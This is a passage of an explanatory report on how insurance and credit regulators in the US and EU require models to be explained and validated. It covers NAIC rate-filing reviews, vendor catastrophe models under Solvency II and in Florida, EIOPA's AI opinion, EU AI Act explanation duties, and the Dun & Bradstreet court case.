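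Like a lender's points table, the factor table shows exactly how the model sets a price, but a factor in it can still be unsound. The NAIC warns that a GLM in effect treats the data as fully credible however little there is, so a factor based on 40 drivers can look as solid as one based on 40,000 unless the reviewer also sees the range around each estimate. A factor can also come from another model. For example, the table might show that a poor credit-based insurance score adds 30% to the price, but not how a vendor calculated the score. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, complained in *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* that Maine had begun demanding previously undisclosed details about models that use these scores.

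A factor also doesn't show why people with a given characteristic make more claims. While the NAIC was drafting its white paper, *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, by the insurers' trade association NAMIC, objected that the draft told regulators to require a causal or intuitive reason for every factor. It argued that this was a major change with no basis in law. NAMIC's members wanted to keep using factors that predict claims even if nobody can say why, which suggests that they were content with a readable table and didn't think they had to understand the risk.

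The Rough Notes column *Actuaries at Play* is harsher about GLMs, comparing them to the letters printed on the outside of a black box. The comparison reasonably describes how the insurer arrives at the factors, but not the multiplication, which any customer could do with a calculator. The NAIC acknowledges that GLMs are harder to explain than the older methods, which considered one characteristic at a time. But if young drivers often park on the street, an insurer that studies age and parking separately can charge them twice for the same risk, while a GLM adjusts for the overlap.

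Readable tables also have a disadvantage for the insurer, because competitors can copy them if the filing becomes public, as it may in some states. R Street (2019) objected that collecting the information the NAIC wanted from insurers could breach confidentiality and expose trade secrets. An insurer might therefore want a model that only its own staff can read.

### Boosted trees have no table

A boosted-tree model sums the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It often predicts claims better than a simple GLM because it finds combinations of characteristics automatically. For instance, it might set young drivers' premiums 40% higher if they own a sports car but only 10% higher if they own a family car, and vary both figures with mileage, district and the age of the car.

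The reviewer then has no age factor to check. A common substitute is a chart of an input's average effect. If half of young drivers own each type of car, the chart would show a 25% increase, the same as in the GLM, even though the model doesn't charge any of them 25% more. An actuary can add the sports-car combination to a GLM as an extra factor, but a boosted-tree model may contain thousands of such combinations.

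The NAIC has adopted separate appendices for different types of model because some questions about GLMs don't apply to other types. For example, not every model produces p-values, which help reviewers judge whether a factor's apparent effect could be due to chance. For a boosted-tree model, reviewers can ask for the number and depth of the trees, a ranking of the inputs by importance, charts of average effects, and tests on held-out data. These are post-hoc explanations and validation evidence, similar to what a bank's validators use.

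Reviewers can also look at the prices themselves, which works equally well for any model. The NAIC's white paper includes a template for "rate disruption", which shows how many existing customers would pay more or less and by how much. If 2% of customers faced increases of more than 25%, the reviewer could ask who they were and what they had in common.

### Fewer advanced models where regulators look hardest

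The NAIC has surveyed insurers about their use of AI. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, summarizes the answers of 194 fairly large home insurers. The survey left out GLMs and asked only about more advanced models:

| Operation | Insurers using advanced models |
|---|---|
| Claims | 54% |
| Underwriting (deciding whom to insure) | 47% |
| Marketing | 47% |
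| Fraud detection | 42% |
| Rating (setting prices) | 35% |
| Loss prevention | 14% |

Life insurers seem less interested in using AI to set prices. Baker Tilly's *NAIC survey reveals continued growth of AI* reports that 18% of 161 companies used AI for pricing or planned to explore it. The NAIC's later survey of health insurers, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), counted generalized linear models, so its totals aren't comparable with those for home insurers.

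The 35% may include home insurers that never filed the advanced model itself, because insurers also used these models for tasks such as sorting customers into rating classes and predicting who would renew. There seems to be no public count of filed machine-learning models. The NAIC keeps a database of models that it and the states have reviewed, but only regulators can see it. In its white paper, which it finished adopting in 2021, the NAIC said most models for personal car and home insurance were GLMs.

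Gaffney suggests that advanced models may be scarcer in rating, underwriting and loss prevention because state departments require transparency. This is plausible for rating, but it doesn't fit the table very well, because underwriting ranks as high as marketing, and loss prevention, which mostly means advice and inspections, ranks last. The type of work also matters. Claims departments use neural networks to assess photographs of damage, which a GLM can't do.

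Marketing is a better comparison with pricing because both rely largely on tables of customer data. The same insurers were 12 percentage points more likely to use advanced models for marketing than for pricing. This gap could be a rough sign of the effect of regulation, but insurers that avoided AI altogether most often said they had no compelling business reason to use it. The other leading reason was that they were waiting for regulatory guidance.

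Insurers also had little interest in explaining prices to customers. Fewer than 10% told customers more than the law required about what data they used and why. Many companies skipped these questions, but those that disclosed more than required had little reason to skip them.

### What AI rules ask insurers to explain

In December 2023 the NAIC approved a model bulletin, a template that each state can issue as its own guidance. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to keep a written program for controlling their AI, covering governance, internal controls and outside vendors. AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text* (2023) reports that trade groups objected to the word "bias" because it wasn't the industry's legal standard. Nearly 30 states had adopted the bulletin by the time the NAIC announced its health survey results.

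Regulators then drew up a questionnaire, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to check those programs. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that insurers were unhappy with it. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, and by August it had become the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Some states used it in examinations and others as a separate inquiry.

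The August draft of the questionnaire, in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), classifies generalized linear models (GLMs) as a machine-learning technique. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in September that the pilot had been expanded. An insurer therefore could not avoid the questionnaire by using an interpretable model, although the draft counts GLMs separately and lets regulators decide which models to examine further.

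The draft also added a request that insurers discuss how they ensure "explainability and transparency" in models that make or recommend decisions. It doesn't define explainability, and the insurer answers in a text box. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators are looking at whether a company can audit and explain an outcome. A company could satisfy the written request with a paragraph about Shapley values, so the answer may reveal little unless an examiner then picks a customer and asks for the reasons behind that customer's price.

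Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that companies should show not just a policy but a case in which a person had challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He thought a monitoring dashboard was weak evidence if it never led to a change. He also said that insurers had mostly told him about their controls in conversation, and that he hadn't seen much documentation.

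The NAIC seems to have published no pilot results on how well insurers could explain their models. The main visible result is the redrafted questionnaire. Regulators planned to consider a final version in November 2026, but by early December there was no public confirmation that they had adopted it.

Colorado is one of two states that go further. Its 2021 insurance law, which is separate from the state's general AI law, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected traits. Insurers must explain to the regulator how they use such data and test for discrimination. The detailed governance rules first covered life insurers, then the state extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. The rules also call for a process that gives customers clear enough information to act on an adverse decision.

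New York's insurance regulator addressed underwriting and pricing in Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. If an insurer refuses someone, limits their coverage or charges them more because of AI or outside data, it should give the specific reasons and the information behind them. The insurer can't use a vendor's trade secrets to justify a vague reason. The CFPB took a similar position, since withdrawn, on lenders that use complex models, but New York also expects insurers to be able to explain the logical link between a model's variables and a customer's risk.

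An insurer with a factor table can produce such reasons by listing the largest factors above 1. But neither state's discrimination tests require a readable model, because an insurer can run them on prices alone. Other states may also put more weight on testing. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports a proposal that would also require insurers to have ways to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

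### Paying for readable models

Akur8, a company founded in Paris in 2018, is probably the clearest example of a vendor that sells readable pricing models. Its software uses machine learning to build GLMs and generalized additive models, which replace some of a GLM's separate factors with smooth curves. An actuary can inspect a curve that shows how price changes with age and correct it where it looks wrong. In September 2024 Akur8 announced that it had raised $120 million and had more than 250 customers. It doesn't publish its prices, so outsiders can't work out what an average customer pays.

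The funding shows that investors expect demand, but it doesn't show what customers want. Akur8 advertises speed, accuracy and transparency together, and customers quoted in its announcements tend to praise them together. No one seems to have independently surveyed its customers on which of the three they would pay for separately. Risk & Insurance's *Insurers Abandon Non-Renewals as Climate Risk Strategy, Yet AI Integration Lags* quotes an industry report that addresses approval more directly, calling explainability "a license to operate".

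A readable model costs very little. Any actuary can fit a GLM with free software such as R, and Microsoft offers a free tool that builds a readable kind of boosted model. An insurer that pays Akur8 must therefore want more than readability, most likely a good model in days instead of months. Readability still limits which products the insurer will consider.

An insurer may choose an explainable model because it wants quick approval, not because it wants to understand the model. Suppose a boosted-tree model would add $4 million a year to an insurer's profits and a GLM would add $3 million, and the insurer expects to replace either one three years from now. If regulators approve the GLM immediately but take a year to approve the boosted-tree model, the GLM adds $9 million over three years and the boosted-tree model adds $8 million over the remaining two. The insurer files the GLM even if none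 of its managers cares how either model works. If regulators approved both immediately, the boosted-tree model would add $12 million and the insurer would choose it.

Europe offers a partial test, because EU law generally bars governments from requiring advance approval of premium rates. Akur8 nevertheless started in France and has large European insurers among its customers. They can't be buying it to get through a rate filing, so either speed or a preference for readable models must explain those sales. Actuaries have good reason to prefer readable models, because they have to change prices quickly when a competitor does, and adjusting one factor is easier than retraining a model and finding out what else changed. But European insurers also answer to supervisors and data protection authorities, so regulation may still affect what they buy.

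*NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (Silverstein, 2026) describes a proposed framework under which outside suppliers of data and models would register with regulators, who could review their products. Vendors could then sell approval more directly, since an insurer might pay extra for a model that regulators already know.

### Opaque models behind readable tables

Insurers can also use an opaque model to design the readable one they file. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2022) describes a method motivated by the conflict between regulators' demand for transparency and the competitive pressure to use complex models. The developer trains a boosted-tree model, measures how its predictions change, on average, with each input, and groups values that have similar effects. For example, drivers aged 35 to 52 become one class if the predictions barely differ across those ages. The developer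 then fits a GLM to the groups and to the combinations that matter most.

The researchers tested this method on six public datasets of insurance claims. The resulting GLM was nearly as accurate as the boosted-tree model it imitated, and it did better than two simpler kinds of imitation. An insurer can therefore file an ordinary-looking table that keeps much of the boosted-tree model's accuracy, without showing regulators that model.

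The NAIC's survey suggests, but doesn't prove, that something like this is common. The 68 home insurers with advanced models in rating mostly built them in-house from ensembles, which combine many models, as boosted trees do. One of the leading uses was working out rating classes, where an opaque model could shape a readable table without setting any prices.

The filed table still accurately describes how the insurer sets prices, because the insurer calculates every price from it. If the insurer proposes a separate surcharge for young owners of sports cars based on an opaque model's output, the reviewer can compare the surcharge with those owners' claims and reject it if the data don't support it.

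The reviewer can't see from the table why the insurer drew the groups where it did. An opaque model might put 30 postal codes in one expensive territory because their claims are similar, or because they happened to have a few bad years at the same time. It might also draw a territory that closely follows where Black residents live. Even if the factor for that territory matched the claims data perfectly, the reviewer would have to ask how the insurer chose the boundaries, or test the prices by race, to find the problem.

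An actuary may use an opaque model to find patterns and still insist on a readable result and on checking each pattern. An insurer gives up profit for understanding if it drops a profitable factor because nobody can explain it. If it files whatever the software suggests, it is paying only for a format that regulators accept. Insurers keep records of the factors they considered and dropped, which state examiners could request.

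## How insurers validate risk models bought from vendors

An insurer can check a surcharge for young drivers against thousands of claims, but it may have insured a stretch of coast for 40 years without seeing a severe hurricane. For rare disasters, it therefore usually buys a catastrophe model, which simulates many thousands of possible storms, floods or earthquakes and estimates the cost of each. The insurer bears the loss if the model is wrong, so it should have more reason than a lender or a hospital to understand the model it bought.

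### Why insurers buy models they can't open

A hurricane model has three main parts. One simulates storms and the wind speed at each insured building. Another converts wind speed into damage, such as 5% of the value of a brick house. The last applies deductibles and policy limits to work out what the insurer pays. Building such a model takes meteorologists, engineers, statisticians and programmers, and few insurers could justify employing them just for their own use. Vendors such as Moody's, Verisk and Cotality spread the cost over many customers. To keep much of the design secret from competitors, they also withhold it from customers.

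Insurers use the results to set prices, decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and work out how much capital they need. If the model underestimates storm losses, all three can be too low. The UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has warned insurers against "unknowingly betting the insurer on any one peril", according to The Insurer's *PRA warns on cat model dependency*. A vendor's model may also leave out some losses. In draft reporting instructions, the PRA (2022) told insurers to include these "non-modelled risks" in their catastrophe figures.

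Like bank managers whose bonuses depend on loan volume, insurers don't always want to find that their model is too optimistic. A higher loss estimate means holding more capital, buying more reinsurance and charging higher prices, which may drive customers away. If the estimate is too low, the storm that would show this may not come for decades.

### What Solvency II requires

Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' finances, and the UK's version of it require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of losses so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. Insurers can calculate this amount with a standard formula or, if their supervisor agrees, with their own internal model, which may include a catastrophe model from a vendor.

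To get permission, the insurer has to pass the use test by showing that it uses the model to run its business. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) ties the test to decision-making and risk management. An insurer that calculated its capital with the model but ignored the results when buying reinsurance would have trouble passing. The test gives managers a reason to learn what the model does, because they have to defend decisions based on it.

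The validation standards require the insurer to keep checking that the model's design still suits the business and that its results match experience. Unlike the US guidance on bank models, these standards are binding. Insurers must also carry out profit and loss attribution. The UK's former version of this rule, the PRA's *Profit and Loss Attribution*, required an insurer to review the causes of each major business unit's profits and losses at least once a year and show how the model's risk categories explained them.

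Suppose a business unit expected a profit of €50 million and made €10 million. Storms explain €15 million of the €40 million shortfall and falling investment values explain €5 million, and the model has a category for each. The other €20 million comes from court rulings that raised the cost of old injury claims. If the model has no category for that risk, the insurer has found a gap in the model.

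Using a third party's model does not exempt an insurer from the requirements for internal models under Article 126 of the directive, which is reproduced in *External models and data* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. The UK has kept the same principle, and the PRA's *External Models and Data* also requires insurers to monitor the limitations of external models. Insurers must therefore validate a vendor's model even if they never see its code.

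### Testing a model by replaying a storm

One way to validate a vendor's model is to run it on a past storm and compare its estimate with the claims the insurer paid. For example, if an insurer paid €90 million after a windstorm and the model estimates €60 million for the same storm and buildings, the estimate is €30 million too low.

The insurer first checks its own data. It finds that it had recorded some buildings at out-of-date values, and correcting them raises the estimate to €66 million. It then compares the model's wind speeds with records from weather stations. They match closely, so the simulated wind probably isn't the problem. Next it breaks down the remaining €24 million:

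| Type of loss | Model, € million | Claims, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 40 | 41 |
| Warehouses | 26 | 41 |
| Clearing debris | Not modeled | 8 |
| Total | 66 | 90 |

The model estimated losses well for houses but badly for warehouses, and it left out debris. One storm could be unusual, so the insurer repeats the test on three others and finds that warehouse claims were about 50% above the estimate each time. It raises the model's warehouse losses by half and adds an allowance for debris. If warehouses account for €100 million of a €300 million once-in-200-years loss, the warehouse correction alone adds roughly €50 million, which the insurer must cover with capital or reinsurance.

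The insurer has improved its estimate without examining how the model works, but it still doesn't know why the model was wrong. The vendor may have based its damage estimates on older warehouses with heavier roofs. A 50% increase would then be too much for old warehouses and too little for new ones, and the insurer would misprice both. An explanation from the vendor would let the insurer correct only the estimates for new warehouses, so it should be willing to pay something for that explanation.

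Replaying past storms also can't verify a model's estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss, the number that matters most for capital. If a loss has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, an insurer has an 86% chance of going 30 years without one. If the true chance is 1 in 100, that figure is still 74%. Thirty years without such a loss are therefore almost no help in telling an accurate model from one that makes the loss seem half as likely as it is. For such rare events, the insurer has to evaluate the reasoning behind the model or rely on someone else's evaluation.

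### What insurers have learned from validation

A UK reform could show which explanations insurers want when the law no longer requires them. In *CP12/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to stop requiring profit and loss attribution, adding that firms could continue it "if it adds value". Insurers would instead submit an analysis of change, which explains why their capital requirement moved over the year. For example, an insurer whose requirement rose by £60 million might attribute £35 million to new business on the coast, £10 million to rebuilding costs and £15 million to an update of the vendor's model. The last figure would give the insurer a reason to question the vendor.

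The PRA dropped the requirement for profit and loss attribution in its 2024 reforms, as PwC confirms. Insurers seem to have wanted the analysis of change much more than profit and loss attribution. The PRA noted in *PS2/24* (2024) that firms already commonly analyzed changes in their capital every year for their own purposes. LCP's *Market Insights Report* (2025), a survey by a consultancy that sells validation services, found that many firms welcomed the end of profit and loss attribution. Some 37% had found it resource-intensive, but 43% found the same of the analysis of change, so the resources required don't fully explain the preference. The analysis also helps managers when they have to tell their boards why the firm needs more capital. Nobody seems to have published how many firms still do profit and loss attribution.

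Much of the rest of validation looks more like paperwork. In LCP's survey, 63% of firms called reporting resource-intensive, more than for any other activity. Another 31% said validating market risk, meaning losses on investments, took a lot of time, though market risk typically contributes less than 10% of the capital requirement. One respondent complained of spending significant time on "immaterial and impossible-to-accurately-model parts of the model". Firms also commonly complained that regulation often hindered their efforts to keep their models simple and clear. If they are right, some rules meant to ensure that firms understand their models make this harder.

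Only 8% of the firms said their boards were deeply involved in reviewing or challenging the internal model, while 71% said they were moderately involved and 20% minimally. These figures are the firms' own judgments of their boards. LCP considers it appropriate for boards to leave the technical work to committees with the right expertise, which is reasonable.

In a 2023 review of the profits insurers assumed in their internal models, the PRA criticized insurers for treating past extreme weather as isolated events without justification and for not challenging their assumptions rigorously, according to Financial Institutions News. An insurer that dismisses a bad storm as an isolated event will expect higher profits, and the PRA found that overestimating profits could significantly affect the capital requirement. Curtis (2023), writing to insurers for the PRA about the review, warned that supervisors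 might ask what the insurers' boards thought of the findings.

City AM's *Insurers falling short in modelling cyber and natural catastrophe risks* reports that, after a stress test, the PRA also found "gaps" and "limitations" in how insurers modeled natural catastrophes and cyberattacks. Insurers had not properly accounted for the rising value of claims. Vendors' secrecy does little to excuse this, because insurers can see the cost of claims in their own records.

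Supervisors write about the problems they find, and the models might have been worse without validation, so this evidence does not prove that validation failed. There seems to be no public case of an insurer rejecting or replacing a vendor's catastrophe model because of what its validators found, but insurers have little reason to announce such decisions, and vendor contracts may forbid it.

Validation is expensive. The PRA estimated that applying for approval of a new internal model cost a firm £20 million on average, and applying for approval of a major change cost £1.75 million. Supervisors had been checking applications against 194 tests and standards. Thirty models had approval in 2023. Firms thought reforms to the approval process could cut application costs by up to 25%, mainly because they would have less to document.

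### Florida's confidential inspections

Florida has dealt with vendors' secrecy by letting a few experts see inside the models. The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to judge hurricane models for home insurance. According to the commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), vendors refused to reveal trade secrets in public meetings, where competitors could listen, but were willing to reveal all of them if the information stayed confidential and under their control.

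A vendor first gives the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology a public document explaining how its model meets each of the commission's standards. Members of an 11-person team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists then inspect the model at the vendor's offices. For example, the team spent four days with Impact Forecasting in April 2025 (*Professional Team Report*, 2025). The commission discusses trade secrets in a closed meeting and votes on the model in public. Florida pays for the commission's work through its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund.

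In 2007, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, withdrew a new version of its hurricane model for adjustments after the inspection team warned that it would not meet the standards, PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported. RMS complained that the commission was not adapting to newer methods. Fixed standards do carry that risk, but the commission has accepted an RMS model under every set of standards since 1997, so the company evidently found a version that passed.

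The commission accepted models from Moody's, Verisk, Cotality, Karen Clark & Company and Impact Forecasting under the 2023 standards, along with Florida's own public model. The next inspections will run from January to April 2027 under standards that include two on AI, one of which covers the use of AI to write software. The commission may be short of expertise by then. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems, though the inspection team still had specialists in all three fields.

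Insurers must base the hurricane part of their home insurance filings on methods or models the commission has accepted. Acceptance is therefore worth a lot to vendors, and Cotality (2025) advertised its 20th consecutive certification. Insurers can read the public documents but not the vendors' trade secrets. The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, and notes that a model can't be expected to match known facts exactly, so acceptance doesn't mean that a model's forecasts are correct.

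The system also bars insurers from modifying an accepted model for a rate filing. If an insurer replayed old storms and found that the model underestimated damage to one type of house, it could not simply raise its loss estimates for those houses, as the insurer in the earlier example did with warehouses. However, a 2023 state law allows insurers to average the results of several models, Insurance Journal reports. If three models estimate the annual hurricane cost of a house at $1,000, $1,400 and $2,100, the average is $1,500. Averaging reduces the harm one bad model can do, but the insurer still doesn't know why the estimates differ.

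### An open platform owned by insurers

Insurers have also funded their own effort to make catastrophe modeling more open. In January 2014, 21 insurers, reinsurers and brokers launched the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, a nonprofit platform they own, which anyone can use to build catastrophe models. Carrier Management (2014) reported that they wanted lower costs as well as transparency. Dickie Whitaker, its project director, told Artemis that the platform "allows you to get your own view of risk". An established modeling firm warned that it could be "open to misuse", according to *Insurers play down ‘misuse’ threat of open source cat model framework*, though such a firm stood to lose business to the platform.

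All of the Oasis platform's software has been free and open-source since 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *Oasis Loss Modelling Framework Offered Open Source, Free of Charge* (2018). This lets an insurer inspect how the software combines simulated storms, damage and policy terms. But developers can still license and sell the models they build for Oasis, so the models themselves may not be open. An insurer might be able to check every step of the calculation without knowing where the vendor got its damage estimates for warehouses.

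The latest membership figures, from an undated Climate-KIC page, are more than 40 insurance members and more than 60 associates. In 2021, 12 organizations, including Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and Lloyd's, committed more than $2 million over two years (Intelligent Insurer, 2021). Split evenly, $2 million is about $83,000 a year each. A shared project should cost each member much less than building its own model, and the total probably excludes staff time. Even so, the commitment is very small compared with the £20 million that a single UK firm might spend to get an internal model approved.

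In February 2026 Oasis announced a hosted version, so that insurers don't have to run the software themselves. It aims to offer models of more than 300 perils from up to 20 providers (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Oasis launches industry-owned not-for-profit cat modelling SaaS platform*). Moody's is connecting the hosted version to its own platform, which should make it easier for Moody's customers to run competitors' models. There seems to be no public figure for how much of insurers' modeling runs on Oasis.

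The new service's backers want to protect insurers' choice of vendors, which has little to do with seeing inside a model. Sibylle Steimen of Allianz, who chairs the Oasis board, said that mergers had significantly reduced that choice, and the new company is structured with the aim of preventing anyone from buying it. Insurers will clearly pay to avoid depending on one supplier. Running several models also helps them notice when one gives results that differ from the rest, even if they can't see inside any of them.

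### EIOPA's opinion on AI

Insurers were buying catastrophe models from vendors without being able to inspect their workings long before they began buying modern AI, and EIOPA now suggests similar ways of handling both. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) advises national supervisors on AI that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. This includes AI for pricing car insurance or detecting fraud, but not for pricing individuals' life and health insurance. The opinion doesn't mention catastrophe models, but EIOPA points out that existing law requires insurers to control their mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

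EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain the outcomes of AI systems "meaningfully", in proportion to the risk. They can choose an explainable model, or use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one, much as some insurers use boosted trees to design a factor table. They can also use tools such as SHAP and LIME if they document and address the tools' assumptions and limits. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive explanation of how the system works. Customers who ask should get a simple account of how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them.

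An insurer can sometimes use AI that it can't fully explain. If a system that reads photographs or text is too complex to explain and has no suitable alternative, the insurer can compensate by controlling its data better or adding human oversight. If intellectual property limits what a vendor will disclose, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits, and the insurer's own testing and monitoring. The insurer should still get adequate information about the system's training data, capabilities and limits. A vendor with good documentation and a product that passes tests could therefore satisfy an insurer without explaining individual outputs.

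Insurance Europe (2025), the insurers' trade association, objected that supervisors might treat the draft opinion's expectations as binding. The final opinion states that it creates no new requirements, but an insurer may still find it hard to refuse a supervisor who asks for an explanation. EIOPA plans to review supervisors' practices in August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication. The review may show whether supervisors ask for explanations or accept audits and oversight instead.

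## What the EU AI Act and Colorado's law require to be explained

EIOPA's opinion covers insurers' AI that the EU AI Act does not classify as high-risk. The Act sets its own duties to explain for high-risk systems. Some of these systems serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as scoring individuals' credit, pricing life and health insurance, and choosing among job applicants. Others are part of products that EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

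### Who has to receive what

The Act has no single duty to explain a model. Its duties differ in who must receive the information, and a company can meet some of them without knowing how its model works. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the latest changes marked. These are the main duties, with "deployer" meaning an organization that uses a system:

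| Article | Who receives the information | Key words | Can a company comply without understanding the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Authorities | "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form" | Mostly |
| 13 | Deployers | "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Depends on what "interpret" means |
| 14 | Staff who oversee the system | "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" | Depends on what "interpret" means |
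| 50 | The public | "marked in a machine-readable format" | Yes |
| 86 | People affected by a decision | "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" | Possibly |

The technical file under Article 11 covers a system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. A developer can write most of this from its own records. It can report that it trained a network on 200,000 past loans and how often the network was right, without knowing why the network rejected any particular applicant. The developer must also assess in the file which technical measures deployers need to interpret the system's outputs. This requirement gives the developer a reason to consider explanation tools, but the developer may conclude that deployers don't need them.

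Article 13 matters most to anyone selling explanations, and its meaning is unclear. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score of 0.3. On a narrow reading, a lender can interpret the score if the instructions state that about 30% of applicants with that score default, which requires only validation evidence. On a broader reading, the lender must also be able to tell whether late payments or a short credit history caused the score, which requires an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation. The article's list of what instructions must contain slightly favors the narrow reading, because it requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

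Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret its output and override it. A bank could do much of this by training its staff and letting them overrule the model. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers might take into account, and adding them wouldn't necessarily improve oversight. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, highlighted X-rays did little to help clinicians resist a biased model, yet a hospital could cite similar highlights as evidence that it complies.

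Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Developers must ensure that chatbot users know they are talking to an AI, and must mark generated images and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must label deepfakes. A company can do all of this without knowing why its model produced a particular output.

Article 86 comes closest to a US adverse action notice. Someone harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies even if an employee made the final decision. A lender might answer that its software scored the applicant at 540 and that it refuses anyone below 600. This describes the system's role, but the applicant still wouldn't know what lowered the score. The article doesn't specify whether the reasons for the score count as main elements of the decision,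 so it is unclear whether the lender must give them.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whose doctor relies on AI in a scanner therefore generally has no such right, though the scanner's developer must still give the hospital instructions. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain provisions, including Article 50 but not Article 86, so the penalty for failing to explain a decision depends mostly on national law.

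### A postponement with a large exception

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the changes on June 16, and the Official Journal published them on July 24 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). These are the dates that now apply:

| Duty | Systems | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 11, 13 and 14 | Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
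| Articles 11, 13 and 14 | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 50 | Chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks under Article 50 | Generators already on the market before August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Article 86 | Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026, on paper |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates for high-risk systems as August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The postponement is therefore 16 months for a credit-scoring system and a year for a medical device.

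Article 86 kept its original date because the regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But it probably has little effect yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also gives a grace period to deployers and developers of high-risk systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules begin, which would cover every credit-scoring system in use today. On this reading, a lender has no duty under Article 86 until December 2027, and then only for systems that are new or have significantly changed in design. A court could still disagree, since lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 and didn't.

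The grace period could reduce demand for explanations well after 2027. If a vendor sells one copy of a credit-scoring product before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its product early and avoid redesigning it, even to make it easier to understand. Lenders often retrain their models on newer data, and it isn't clear when retraining would count as a significant change in design.

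EU lawmakers justified the postponement partly by the late arrival of technical standards. Authorities presume that a company following an officially recognized standard meets the corresponding requirement in the Act. Most developers will probably provide a table of error rates if the standards let that satisfy Article 13, but if the standards require reasons for individual outputs, many will have to build or buy a way to produce them. The European Commission must also publish guidelines on applying the requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. Until companies know what the standards and guidelines contain, they have good reason to wait before buying explanation software to comply with the Act.

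Many countries were also slow to appoint the authorities that will check technical files. In its review of the timeline, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only five countries had formally notified the Commission of their national contact points, and three more notifications were awaiting final national decisions. It also notes that the amendments let more companies use a simplified form for their technical files. This option, previously limited to small businesses, now extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million.

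### What Dun & Bradstreet's customer received

The EU already had a right to an explanation before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit bureau's score can count as such a decision if it largely determines another company's final choice. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right.

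In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

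This explanation didn't tell her how the data led to her score. Even if a model gives equal weight to age, address and sex, any of them could have raised or lowered the result. The explanation also seems to have been unfaithful, because the information the firm sent suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

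The firm argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more, but an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that it had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the firm provided nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the firm had done enough. The woman went to another court, which asked the Court of Justice what the law required. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after the 2019 ruling. A scoring firm watching this case had little reason to expect a quick penalty for a poor explanation.

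The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A firm can't satisfy this by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its model is too complicated. US rules on credit notices are less strict about what must be explained, because they let a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

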